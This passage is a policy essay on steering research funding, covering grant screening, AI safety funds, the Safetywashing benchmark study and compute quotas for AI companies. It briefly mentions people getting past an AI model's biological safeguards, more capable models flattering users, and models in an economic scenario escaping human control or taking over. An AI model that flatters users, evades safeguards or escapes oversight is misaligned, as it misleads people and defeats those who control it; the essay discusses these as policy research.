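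*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a 2026 study of Norway and Switzerland by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), is even more discouraging. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but across everything the recipients published, there was no clear evidence that they changed topic more than scientists with ordinary grants. RoRI warns that programmes vary widely and that publications don't capture some of their effects, such as patents and contracts.

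Targeted money probably produces work on the chosen topic while the funding lasts, especially when the funder seeks out newcomers. This may be enough if the aim is a finished product, such as a better respirator. But a defence that needs constant attention, such as monitoring for new pathogens, needs people who will stay, so a series of three-year grants could have little lasting effect.

### Benefits that land somewhere else

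A grant can also help fields the funder never meant to support. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, traced NIH money to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies. They grouped the grants into research areas by disease, scientific approach and year. NIH might spend more on areas that were already promising, so a simple comparison could credit its money with discoveries that would have happened anyway.

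Azoulay and colleagues got around this by using luck. At the time, each NIH institute ranked its applications by score and funded them in order until the money ran out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off were about equally good. The researchers took the 25 applications on either side of it and assumed that each research area would normally have half of its applications in that range funded. An area with more than half funded had received a windfall, and they checked whether companies later took out more patents related to it.

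An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more company patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 5.4. A second method, which is more open to bias but much more precise, gave 3.2. At these rates, it takes about $125 million to produce one patent linked to a drug in late trials or already approved.

The same $10 million produced 1.4 patents mainly about the disease NIH had meant to study and 2.2 mainly about other diseases. (These add up to more than the total of 2.7 because some patents seem to count in both groups.) Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a cancer institute funding a study of cell division in frog embryos that may turn out to be useful for research on ageing.

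A funder with a defensive quota can label a grant as defensive without knowing where the results will be useful. Basic research on vaccines for one virus might help protect people against several others, or might help someone make a virus more dangerous. Refusing a risky flu project also won't stop similar knowledge from emerging in a neighbouring field. Spillovers are probably smaller for work close to a finished product. A cheaper air filter, for example, is unlikely to be much use for anything except cleaning air. A funder that cares more about the direction of research than its volume therefore has some reason to prefer such work to basic science.

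### Would it have happened anyway?

Additionality matters for refusals as well as for grants. If there is an 80% chance that someone else will pay for a dangerous project, refusing it removes only 20% of the expected harm and 20% of the expected benefit. A project with more expected harm than benefit is therefore still worth refusing, but the refusal matters less when another funder is likely.

The exception is when the other funder would be less careful. Suppose the first funder could halve a project's risk by insisting on a better laboratory, and the second would require no precautions. Refusing then leaves the public safer only if the chance that the project finds the second funder is below one half. Anyone who wants to approve a dangerous project can use this argument, so a funder should want good evidence that the rival exists.

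*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found no significant difference between successful and unsuccessful applicants in how much they published or how often others cited them, although the winners later had more research income. Along with the Swedish results, this suggests that many rejected scientists continue their research without the grant.

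A laboratory that loses money it was counting on may shrink quickly. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, studied NIH grants whose renewal was late. From three months before the interruption to a year after it, the affected laboratories cut their spending by half, mostly by paying less to staff. Laboratories with other grants cut less. Losing access to funding can also push scientists into different subjects. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) reports that American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues found it harder to get funding and often changed topics, and that those who switched lost less.

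None of these scientists lost funding because their work was dangerous. A project that a funder rejects for safety reasons may be scientifically excellent, and so more attractive to other funders than an ordinary rejected project. But those funders may refuse it for the same reason, particularly if they share information with the first, as signatories of the bio funders' compact promise to do.

Defensive grants raise the opposite worry, that public or charitable money may replace money companies were about to spend. Economists call this crowding out. Azoulay and colleagues tested for it by counting all company patents in related areas, including those that did not build directly on NIH's work. The total rose slightly more than the number of patents that cited NIH research. It would not have risen if NIH's money had merely replaced private money. Companies may still have cut some of their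 own spending, but if so, other gains made up for it.

ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017), a think-tank report, reaches a similar conclusion for energy. Companies funded by ARPA-E later raised more private capital than other clean energy start-ups. This evidence is weaker because ARPA-E tries to pick good companies, which investors might have backed anyway, and because ITIF was arguing against a proposal to close the agency.

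Companies have little reason to pay for protection against pandemics, so public funding for it should crowd out little private spending. It would crowd out more where customers already want the defence, as with security software for banks. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge falls in between, because volunteers could not have paid for the tools but commercial AI companies soon built similar ones.

A defensive grant can also displace other defensive work by hiring the people who were doing it. If it takes $1 million a year to get a scientist to change research direction even slightly, the supply of specialists is roughly fixed for a few years. A funder that doubles its budget may mainly raise their salaries, unless it also pays to train new specialists.

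### Does faster science shorten the dangerous period?

Timing complicates efforts to steer research towards defence, because scientific progress brings forward both dangers and defences. In an example Clancy gave 80,000 Hours, faster progress makes people safer. A dangerous technology is due in year 10 and the cure in year 30, so the danger lasts 20 years. If science moves twice as fast, they arrive in years 5 and 15, and the danger lasts only 10 years. With a 1% chance of catastrophe in each dangerous year, the total chance falls from about 18% to about 10%.

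The benefit depends on a lasting increase in the speed of science. A single extra year of science, as in Clancy's main model, would move the dates to years 9 and 29, so the danger would start sooner but still last 20 years. The earlier start is slightly worse if something else, such as transformative AI, might otherwise have prevented the danger.

Clancy puts the chance of such an upheaval at 2% a year. If an upheaval would end the danger, people can expect about 13.5 dangerous years at the present pace of science and 13.8 with one extra year of science. Permanently doubling the pace would cut the 13.5 years to 8.2, but no funder could do that. A permanent 10% increase, which is closer to what reformers hope for, would cut them to 12.7.

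Critics reply that many defences depend on institutions more than on discoveries. Governments have to negotiate rules, health agencies have to train staff, and factories have to be ready to make vaccines. Faster research does little to speed up this work. Suppose the main protection is an international monitoring network that will be ready in year 15 however fast science moves. Doubling the speed of science would lengthen the dangerous period from five years to ten, because the dangerous technology would arrive in year 5 instead of year 10.

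The critics have another point in their favour, because a vaccine may need billions of users while a weapon needs only one. A cure discovered in year 15 might not protect most people until decades later.

A third possibility is that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries. If the danger will arrive in year 10 whatever funders do, faster science will make the cure arrive sooner but not the danger.

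| What determines the dates | Dangerous years at the present pace | Dangerous years if science is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Science determines both | 20 | 10 |
| The defence is an institution, ready in year 15 | 5 | 10 |
| The danger arrives in year 10 regardless | 20 | 5 |

The third case is less clear-cut than it looks, because people may be unable to use a discovery even after it is published. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that advanced biology has usually required hands-on training and a team, which makes it hard for one person to misuse. He worries that AI will weaken this barrier. While the barrier lasts, a funder can still delay the danger by not paying to make difficult techniques easy, even if the underlying science is decades old.

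Different technologies probably belong in different rows, so a single answer for all of science would be of little use. A funder can instead ask what is holding up a particular defence. More research is the obvious remedy if nobody knows how to make a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, but if the vaccine exists and no factory is ready to produce it, more research mainly makes the next danger arrive sooner.

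### Small funders and dominant ones

NIH paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008, according to Azoulay and colleagues. Companies paid for 59% and all foundations together for about 4%. So even the world's largest public funder of medical research controlled well under half of its field. But a government that sets one rule for all its agencies can control much more of a narrow field, such as academic work on dangerous pathogens.

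A foundation that funds a small part of a field can't stop much research by refusing grants. It should still refuse the worst projects, but it would reduce the risk more by persuading other funders to do the same. Wrongly refusing a harmless study also does less damage when the funder is small, because the scientist has a fair chance of finding the money elsewhere. A small funder can therefore be stricter than a large one.

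A small funder's ordinary grants barely change when dangers or cures arrive, so it can mostly ignore the argument about timing and look for defences that nobody else will pay for. Grants to improve science as a whole are different, because a small funder that found a way to speed up all research by 10% would bring both dangers and cures forward for everyone. It would then need to judge which row of the table applied.

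When one funder controls most of a field, a project it refuses will often not happen. Its refusals can therefore prevent more harm than a smaller funder's, but they can also do more harm if they block research such as a harmless tuberculosis study. This makes accurate screening most important where one funder dominates.

A funder's influence may also reach work it doesn't pay for. *Science under Threat?* (2026) looks at economics research after the US government flagged certain words in grant documents. Economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money used those words less, even in papers that acknowledged no federal grant. Some may have changed only their wording. But if scientists avoid a subject because they are unsure what a dominant funder will allow, a vague safety rule could discourage useful research well beyond the funder's own grants.

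The dominant funder can also choose the order in which it supports work. If a defence depends on institutions such as a monitoring network, the funder can pay for those first and hold back the riskiest techniques until they are running. It would need to keep paying long enough for specialists to build careers in that work, because they readily return to their old subjects. If the dangerous knowledge is already public, holding back the rest of biology gains very little, and the funder should spend its money on finishing and deploying the defence.

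## Grants for AI research

Companies pay for most of the research that makes AI more capable. Scientists outside these companies rely on grants or on free use of company models. The funders and companies that provide this support can screen proposals for danger or reserve money for safety research, much as funders do in biology. But proposals are hard to screen because a better training method isn't tied to any particular weapon or victim, and money reserved for safety can also make AI more useful, since the same work often does both.

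### Stanford's condition for funding

The committees that protect research participants can do little about AI's wider effects. Under US rules, they must ignore the long-range consequences of applying new knowledge, and a study of an algorithm may have no participants. In 2020 Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who include the people who ran the review, describe its first year in *ESR* (2021). The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) agreed not to release grant money until researchers had completed the review.

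Applicants write about a page on what could go wrong for society, for particular groups or for other countries. For each risk, they also state a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and explain how their own design follows that principle. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

HAI judges scientific merit first and sends a panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and score their concern from one to five. The panel discusses the most worrying projects, then either clears them or asks the researchers to respond. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but HAI makes the final decision.

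In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. That does not by itself show that the review was a formality, because the panel aimed to improve proposals rather than reject them, and it pointed out new risks in 26 of the small projects.

Some of the improvements were modest. One team wanted to develop a sensor that detects stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to spy on staff. After two rounds of discussion, the researchers promised to explain the sensor's privacy features in every paper they published. That may influence other scientists, but it would not bind a company that copied the sensor.

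Another team planned AI models for remote sensing, such as the analysis of satellite images, to help with environmental problems. The researchers admitted that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but made the familiar argument that the harm would happen anyway because such governments could already build their own. The panel pointed out that this argument rested on an assumption, then cleared the project without asking for a reply.

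Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would repeat it only if they had to. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change they had made. There was no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied partly because of the review. The survey is decent evidence that scientists will tolerate this kind of screening, but much weaker evidence that it makes their work safer.

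By November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the National Science Foundation (NSF). The Stanford Daily reported that the board had also received requests to review projects outside the usual grant process. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%.

One team was planning software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While using the review's template, the researchers realised that someone could use the software to find poisons. They consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the review for help. The review's staff then began developing a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. This case is better evidence for the review than the survey is, because a written question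 led scientists to notice a serious danger and act on it.

Stanford HAI still requires the statement. Its *2026 Seed Grants* call, which closed in August, offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and listed the review's recommendations among the selection criteria. In the round announced that April, 272 teams competed for 29 grants, according to HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026). Only about one team in nine was funded, so applicants have good reason to take the panel's questions seriously.

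The panel does not look for the danger that AI as a whole will advance too fast. The review's instructions to applicants, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggest four kinds of risk: unrepresentative data, failure to involve the people affected, misuse, and harm to particular groups. None of the seven common risks that Stanford HAI lists concerns faster AI progress either. HAI even gives preference to projects on new learning methods, among other things.

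A panel could add a question about AI progress, but the answers might not help much. Suppose a professor uses a $75,000 grant to look for a cheaper way to train AI models. If the professor finds one, every AI company can use it. The professor can't predict what they will build with it or promise that they will build it safely. Because the risk is spread across many companies, a page of commitments from one laboratory does little to reduce it.

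Most funders ask for less than Stanford does. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that NSF and its British and European counterparts stress public benefit when they ask about a project's impact, so applicants have little incentive to mention harm. Stanford HAI suggested that NSF ask about harms in the same part of the application and add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels. This would cost less than a separate review.

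Conferences also check AI papers for ethical problems, but only after the researchers have done the work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others with conditions. In 2023 the chairs of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers that had received ethics flags. A funder can ask the same ethical questions before the team has chosen its data and methods.

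### Free credits from Anthropic

Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives scientists at universities and non-profits free use of the company's Claude AI models. A successful team gets up to $20,000 in credits for six months. Anthropic selects applicants by scientific merit, potential impact and technical feasibility. It also screens them to make sure that the research could not enable harmful uses of biology, as required by the programme's rules, which were updated in August 2026.

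The assessment covers biological misuse but not AI progress. Computer science is an eligible field, and none of the published criteria would count against a team that wanted Claude's help making AI models more capable. Such a criterion would be surprising, since Anthropic makes its money by selling capable models.

Even for biology, refusing an application prevents little. Anthropic tells scientists who can't wait for a decision that they can buy credits, and a rejected applicant could presumably do the same. The assessment therefore keeps Anthropic from subsidising a dangerous project, but it may not stop the scientist from carrying it out with the same model.

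Monitoring during the project probably matters more than assessing applicants beforehand. Scientists with free credits must follow the usual acceptable-use rules, and Anthropic's staff take action when an account breaks them too often. This isn't foolproof. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some people had got around its biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. They were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm. They might well have passed an assessment of their credentials and plans.

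The same monitoring can hinder defensive work. Some safety researchers try to break a model's safeguards so that the company can fix them. Anthropic calls this research crucial but does not exempt AI for Science participants from its rules, so those who do it risk losing access. The programme also excludes unreleased models, which Anthropic reserves for a few testing partners. A funder that screens for misuse needs some way to let trusted researchers simulate misuse in their work.

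### Biology done only on a computer

The US government's 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research applies to a scientist who designs a pathogen on a computer and plans to make it. Scientists may use federal money to develop software that designs new biological agents, or to produce the designs alone, unless the project involves a country, institution or person of concern. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy gives that group no power to review grants.

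The best argument for this exemption is that a design can't infect anyone. Someone has to make it and test it, and as the Congressional Research Service notes, it may not work. Reviewers can therefore wait until someone proposes to make something. Similar software also helps scientists discover drugs and work out the shapes of proteins. A rule covering all of it would send many harmless projects to a federal panel that did not seem to be operating in early December 2026.

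The exemption also suits the Trump administration's wider aims. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* mentions the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, whose priorities include biotechnology.

Critics can reply that one person may design a pathogen and another make it. An American university might publish design software that someone else uses in a private laboratory the funding ban does not cover. The policy also directs scientists to consider "informational" risks, so it is strange to exempt projects whose only product is information.

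Much then depends on the companies that sell synthetic DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House released a policy that requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. The policy may not place any duties on the developers of design software, and it does not cover science without federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that funding gap. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for this, signing an open letter in favour of mandatory screening.

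Even universal screening could miss some dangerous sequences. NIST, the US standards agency, has warned that existing tools might not detect those designed by AI. As design software improves, governments can rely less on suppliers to recognise what they are selling.

The exemption seems reasonable for most computational biology but too broad for a few projects. Agencies could review proposals to train AI on the most sensitive data about dangerous pathogens and leave the rest alone. The current exception to the exemption depends on who takes part rather than on what the software can do. A harmless model of plant proteins could lose its funding because of a collaborator in a country of concern, while a far more dangerous model built entirely at an American university would remain exempt.

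### Money reserved for AI safety

A funder can also reserve money for AI safety without having to identify dangerous proposals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. In early 2025 Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for safety research, and Coefficient Giving offered $40 million. That July the UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, including a contribution from OpenAI.

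Open calls like these are small compared with the roughly $1 billion in AI grants of all kinds that a member of Coefficient Giving's team expected for 2026.

AI safety research was a small field when these funds began. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety made up about 2% of the AI research published between 2017 and 2022. That share depends on what counts as safety research, as does any measure of a funder's success in supporting it.

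Defining the category is harder in AI than in nanotechnology, where auditors could decide that a water filter belonged under a different heading. In AI, a grant for a single result may belong under both safety and capability. The best-known example is training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop this method to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

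A call for proposals can list topics such as honesty or human oversight, but a project's topic doesn't determine what effects its results will have. For example, an AI system that gives fewer wrong answers is less likely to cause an accident, but it may also be more helpful to someone who wants to cause harm.

### When a safety score rises with ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments about these topics with measurements. They wanted to know whether benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models, measured safety or just general ability. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit.

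They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests.

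The team then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A positive figure in the table means that more capable models tended to look safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
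|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists known tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
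| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four benchmarks in the table therefore correlated with general ability at least as strongly as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this kind of overlap.

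A company could raise its score on these benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also warn that scientists have an incentive to describe capability research as safety research when they apply for grants. Such relabeling is plausible, especially as safety funding grows, but they did not examine any applications or estimate how often it happens.

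The results at the bottom of the table are more useful to a funder. More capable models were more likely to flatter users and had more knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies' ordinary work was making these problems worse, so a grant to reduce them was unlikely to pay for work that would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on flaws that will persist or worsen as models improve.

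Defenders of the other benchmarks can reasonably reply that a comparison between models doesn't show what a particular technique does to one model. Ren and colleagues give an example themselves. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, follows general accuracy almost perfectly across models, but it can still show which of two techniques improves that match more in the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they think researchers tend to drop such controlled comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

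Some researchers also argue that future AI systems could become more capable without becoming safer, even if safety and ability have risen together so far. For example, an AI might keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but pursue the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues respond that existing benchmarks don't measure this danger, so a better score isn't evidence of progress against it. Both sides may be right, since the problem could be worth funding even though nobody yet has a good test for it.

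A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is valuable, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that assigned random scores would have no such correlation and would measure nothing. If funders rewarded low correlations alone, applicants could design tests that met the target without making anyone safer.

The sample was also small. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low, but with 26 models, a measured 40% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. The models are also old. Companies have since put much more effort into making newer models resist tricks and withhold dangerous information, so the figures for these benchmarks may no longer hold. The method is easy to repeat, and a funder could pay someone to update the table every year.

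### Testing for both effects

A funder can ask safety researchers to measure their project's effect on capability too. The researchers would apply their technique to a fixed model and report how its scores change on both safety and general capability tests. If the model becomes more truthful while its general scores stay the same, the project has probably improved safety in particular. If both rise, the funder should ask whether a slightly larger model would have done as well without the technique.

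This works for techniques but not for theory or for research that explains how models work without changing them. For those projects, a funder still has to rely on judgement. It could ask applicants who would use the result and for what, then put the same question to a capability researcher who can tell whether a company would want it.

A safety fund that accidentally spends half its money on capability research can still reduce risk overall, because a dollar of real safety research probably removes more risk than a dollar of capability research adds. Companies already spend so much on capability that another university project will usually add very little, whereas a neglected safety problem may have only a few people working on it. In most cases, the main harm from a mislabelled grant is the loss of the safety research that the money could have funded.

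The exception is a discovery that every company would adopt, such as a much cheaper way to train models, because one small grant could speed up the whole industry. A safety fund should screen such proposals most closely, including those from well-known safety researchers. Ren and colleagues argue, though they did not measure it, that people often treat these researchers' work as safety research by default.

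## Compute shares and project reviews inside AI companies

AI companies pay for their own research from sales and investment, so no grant reviewer reads a proposal before the work begins. Their most important budget is computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use.

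Research uses a large part of this pool. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. According to Anthropic's accounts, serving paying customers made up at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

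Some company projects are dangerous on their own, such as a training run that might produce a model able to break into protected computers. But much of the risk comes from the many small experiments with data and training methods that companies use to improve their models. A reviewer might find no reason to refuse any one of these experiments, although together they bring dangerous systems closer. Several people have therefore proposed portfolio quotas for how a company divides its computing power, similar to those for how a funder divides its money.

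### How much the proposals would reserve

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They based the share on research spending, so serving more customers would not by itself raise the amount a company was expected to spend.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70% of their total compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving up to 5% for capability research. The group is confident that strict limits would be right once AI can do all of a company's programming. Its members disagree about whether to impose them sooner, but they would all start with a trial, such as a 5–20% minimum for safety research.

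*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting capability research directly. In its example, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Monitoring for misuse rises from 4% to 11%, as does research that barely affects capability, which includes much safety research. The remaining 7% stays idle.

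These shares are illustrative. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* roughly estimates that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Its two authors doubt that a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting.

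Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, and that research led by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure includes compute used to serve customers. If research took 73% of the company's total compute, safety work's share of that total would be about 4%.

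| | Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Safety as a share of all research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | no rule | no rule | no rule | at least 33% |
| AI Futures Project | at least 70% | at most 5% | at least 25% | at least 83% |
| Dean and Larsen's example, before | 19% | 66% | 4% | 6% |
| Dean and Larsen's example, after | 51% | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | – | – | – | 6% |

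The last column counts all of Dean and Larsen's non-capability research as safety research, which slightly overstates safety's share in their example. Their plan would still just meet Bengio and colleagues' demand, even though it sets no minimum for safety, because cutting capability research raises safety's share of what is left.

One week is a short sample, and a single large training run could lower the safety share. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its figures would shift if AI developers coordinated to slow down. The company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

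A target for safety's share of research compute has very different effects depending on where the extra compute comes from. Suppose Anthropic had 100 units of research compute, used six for safety, and wanted to raise safety's share to one third. It could move about 27 units from capability research, cutting that research's compute by 29%. Or it could leave capability research alone and take the compute from customers, but safety would then need 47 units in total, nearly eight times as much as it has.

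### Who gives up the compute

Gan built an economic model to compare the two sources. It covers one AI company during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do all programming and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A regulator decides how the company divides its compute, aiming to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator cannot reduce service to customers by more than a set amount or delay any advance by more than 12 months, since a rival might otherwise overtake the company.

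In Gan's scenario, a company moving at full speed gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute supply doubles every six months. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18-month and 75% figures from the AI Futures Project, which had offered them only as an example.

Half of the danger depends on time, because a capable model has more chances to escape control the longer the company uses it. The other half comes from each increase in ability, however fast or slowly it happens. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds by the same proportion. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is

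*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*),

so a 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

Gan assumes that half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no compute of its own, since a company learns something just by studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that safety receives. With a share of *s* per cent, the company learns at

½ + ½√(*s*/5)

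times the normal rate. Tripling the safety share from 5% to about 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. But the knowledge accumulates. By month 18 it has cut the danger to 12% of what it would have been with no safety learning, compared with 21% at the normal rate.

Suppose customers supply all the extra compute and lose 11.5% of the service they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the shares stay constant, safety can have 14.8% of compute and customers keep 35.2%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 58%, with no delay to capability research.

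The regulator can reduce risk further for the same loss of service by using more of the safety compute early. A simple schedule gives safety 26% of compute until the company is 30% of the way to the final level of ability, then returns it to 5%, which cuts the risk to 52%. Gan's best schedule has 12 stages and cuts the risk to 51%. It starts with more than a third of compute in safety and falls to 5% by the halfway point. Giving compute to safety early takes less service from customers, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them, and the knowledge gained protects against everything that comes later. A constant share, which most quota proposals describe, gets about 70% of the possible benefit.

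Gan also tried a starting risk of 25%, and the same kind of schedule cut it to 14%. *H* falls by about 49%, just as it does when the risk falls from 75% to 51%, even though the benefit looks much smaller. Someone who thinks 75% is absurdly high can therefore still take the calculation seriously if they accept its assumptions about how well safety research works.

Taking the compute from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Each unit of compute moved therefore reduces the danger by 25% more than a unit taken from serving customers. Halving capability research would lengthen the takeoff period by only 4.1 months, because Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of compute and that the compute supply keeps growing.

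But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up when the takeoff period ends. If customers could use all of those chips immediately, they would lose less by supplying the safety compute themselves. They would lose less with compute taken from capability research if they could use none of the freed chips. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under the best schedules Gan found.

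| Service that customers lose | Customers supply all the extra compute | Capability research may supply some; customers can use its chips afterwards | Capability research may supply some; customers cannot use its chips afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Letting the regulator also cut capability research makes little difference when the loss of service is modest, but it matters much more when the loss is large, because customers then have little compute left and value each remaining unit more.

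The answer also depends on how much compute research already uses. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, slowing it loses so little time that it becomes the cheaper source of compute, even when customers could use every chip it frees. Anthropic's figure of at least 73% suggests the company may be above this threshold, but it includes free users, internal use and some safety work.

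### What the result depends on

Gan assumed that safety research works, so the calculation is not evidence that it does. The AI Futures Project guessed that a good system of safety reviews could cut the risk from 75% to around 40%. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as that, leaving capability research alone is better than cutting it, even when customers can't use the chips that the cut would free.

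The advice to spend early rests on a more doubtful assumption, that better models make capability research ten times faster by the end of the takeoff period but don't make safety research any faster. The AI Futures Project expects them to help with both, so it considers extra time near the end the most valuable. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive over the period before a company might do better to increase safety's share relative to customers'. Someone who expects AI to speed up capability research tenfold could easily expect at least a threefold speedup in safety research.

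Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. The company would learn as much from using a third of its chips for safety in the first month as in the last month, when it has eight times as many chips. This assumption makes early safety work look better than it probably is. If the amount mattered too, the case for waiting would be stronger, although knowledge gained early would still protect against more of the danger.

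Safety research that also makes AI more capable would cause another problem for the plan. Gan tested regulators who had to set constant shares before knowing how safety research would turn out. Not knowing added at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk at the smallest loss of service in the table when safety work had no effect on capability, but up to 5.9 points when it advanced capability. So it would be useful to learn how often safety projects improve capability before setting a permanent share.

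Finally, Gan's hypothetical company has no interests of its own and follows the regulator's orders, and the regulator can see what every chip is doing. Without these conditions, real companies would need an auditor.

### Counting what the chips do

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on audited reports of how companies use their compute. Even rules that don't mention compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model for its own research, depend on these reports, because an auditor who can't see all the chips can't tell whether the company is complying.

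Dean and Larsen describe how such a report could work. The company keeps a record of every job its chips run, including the number of hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and data. Some chips are much faster than others, so the company converts the hours into a common unit. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle.

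About every two weeks, the company publishes the totals, its method and an estimate of the error. It also describes perhaps 30 of the projects it classed as non-capability research, chosen at random with a higher chance of selection for projects that used more compute. If capability research had secretly used 10% of the compute in this category, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time, though a reader would still have to recognise it from the description. An outside auditor checks the whole report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry legal penalties, such as their financial filings.

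In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) count work as capability research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. They would rather count too much than too little. They point out that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does, but they want companies to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety. A broad definition spares auditors many of the arguments that safety funders have over grants, but a company close to its cap would have less reason to do safety research that also has some commercial use.

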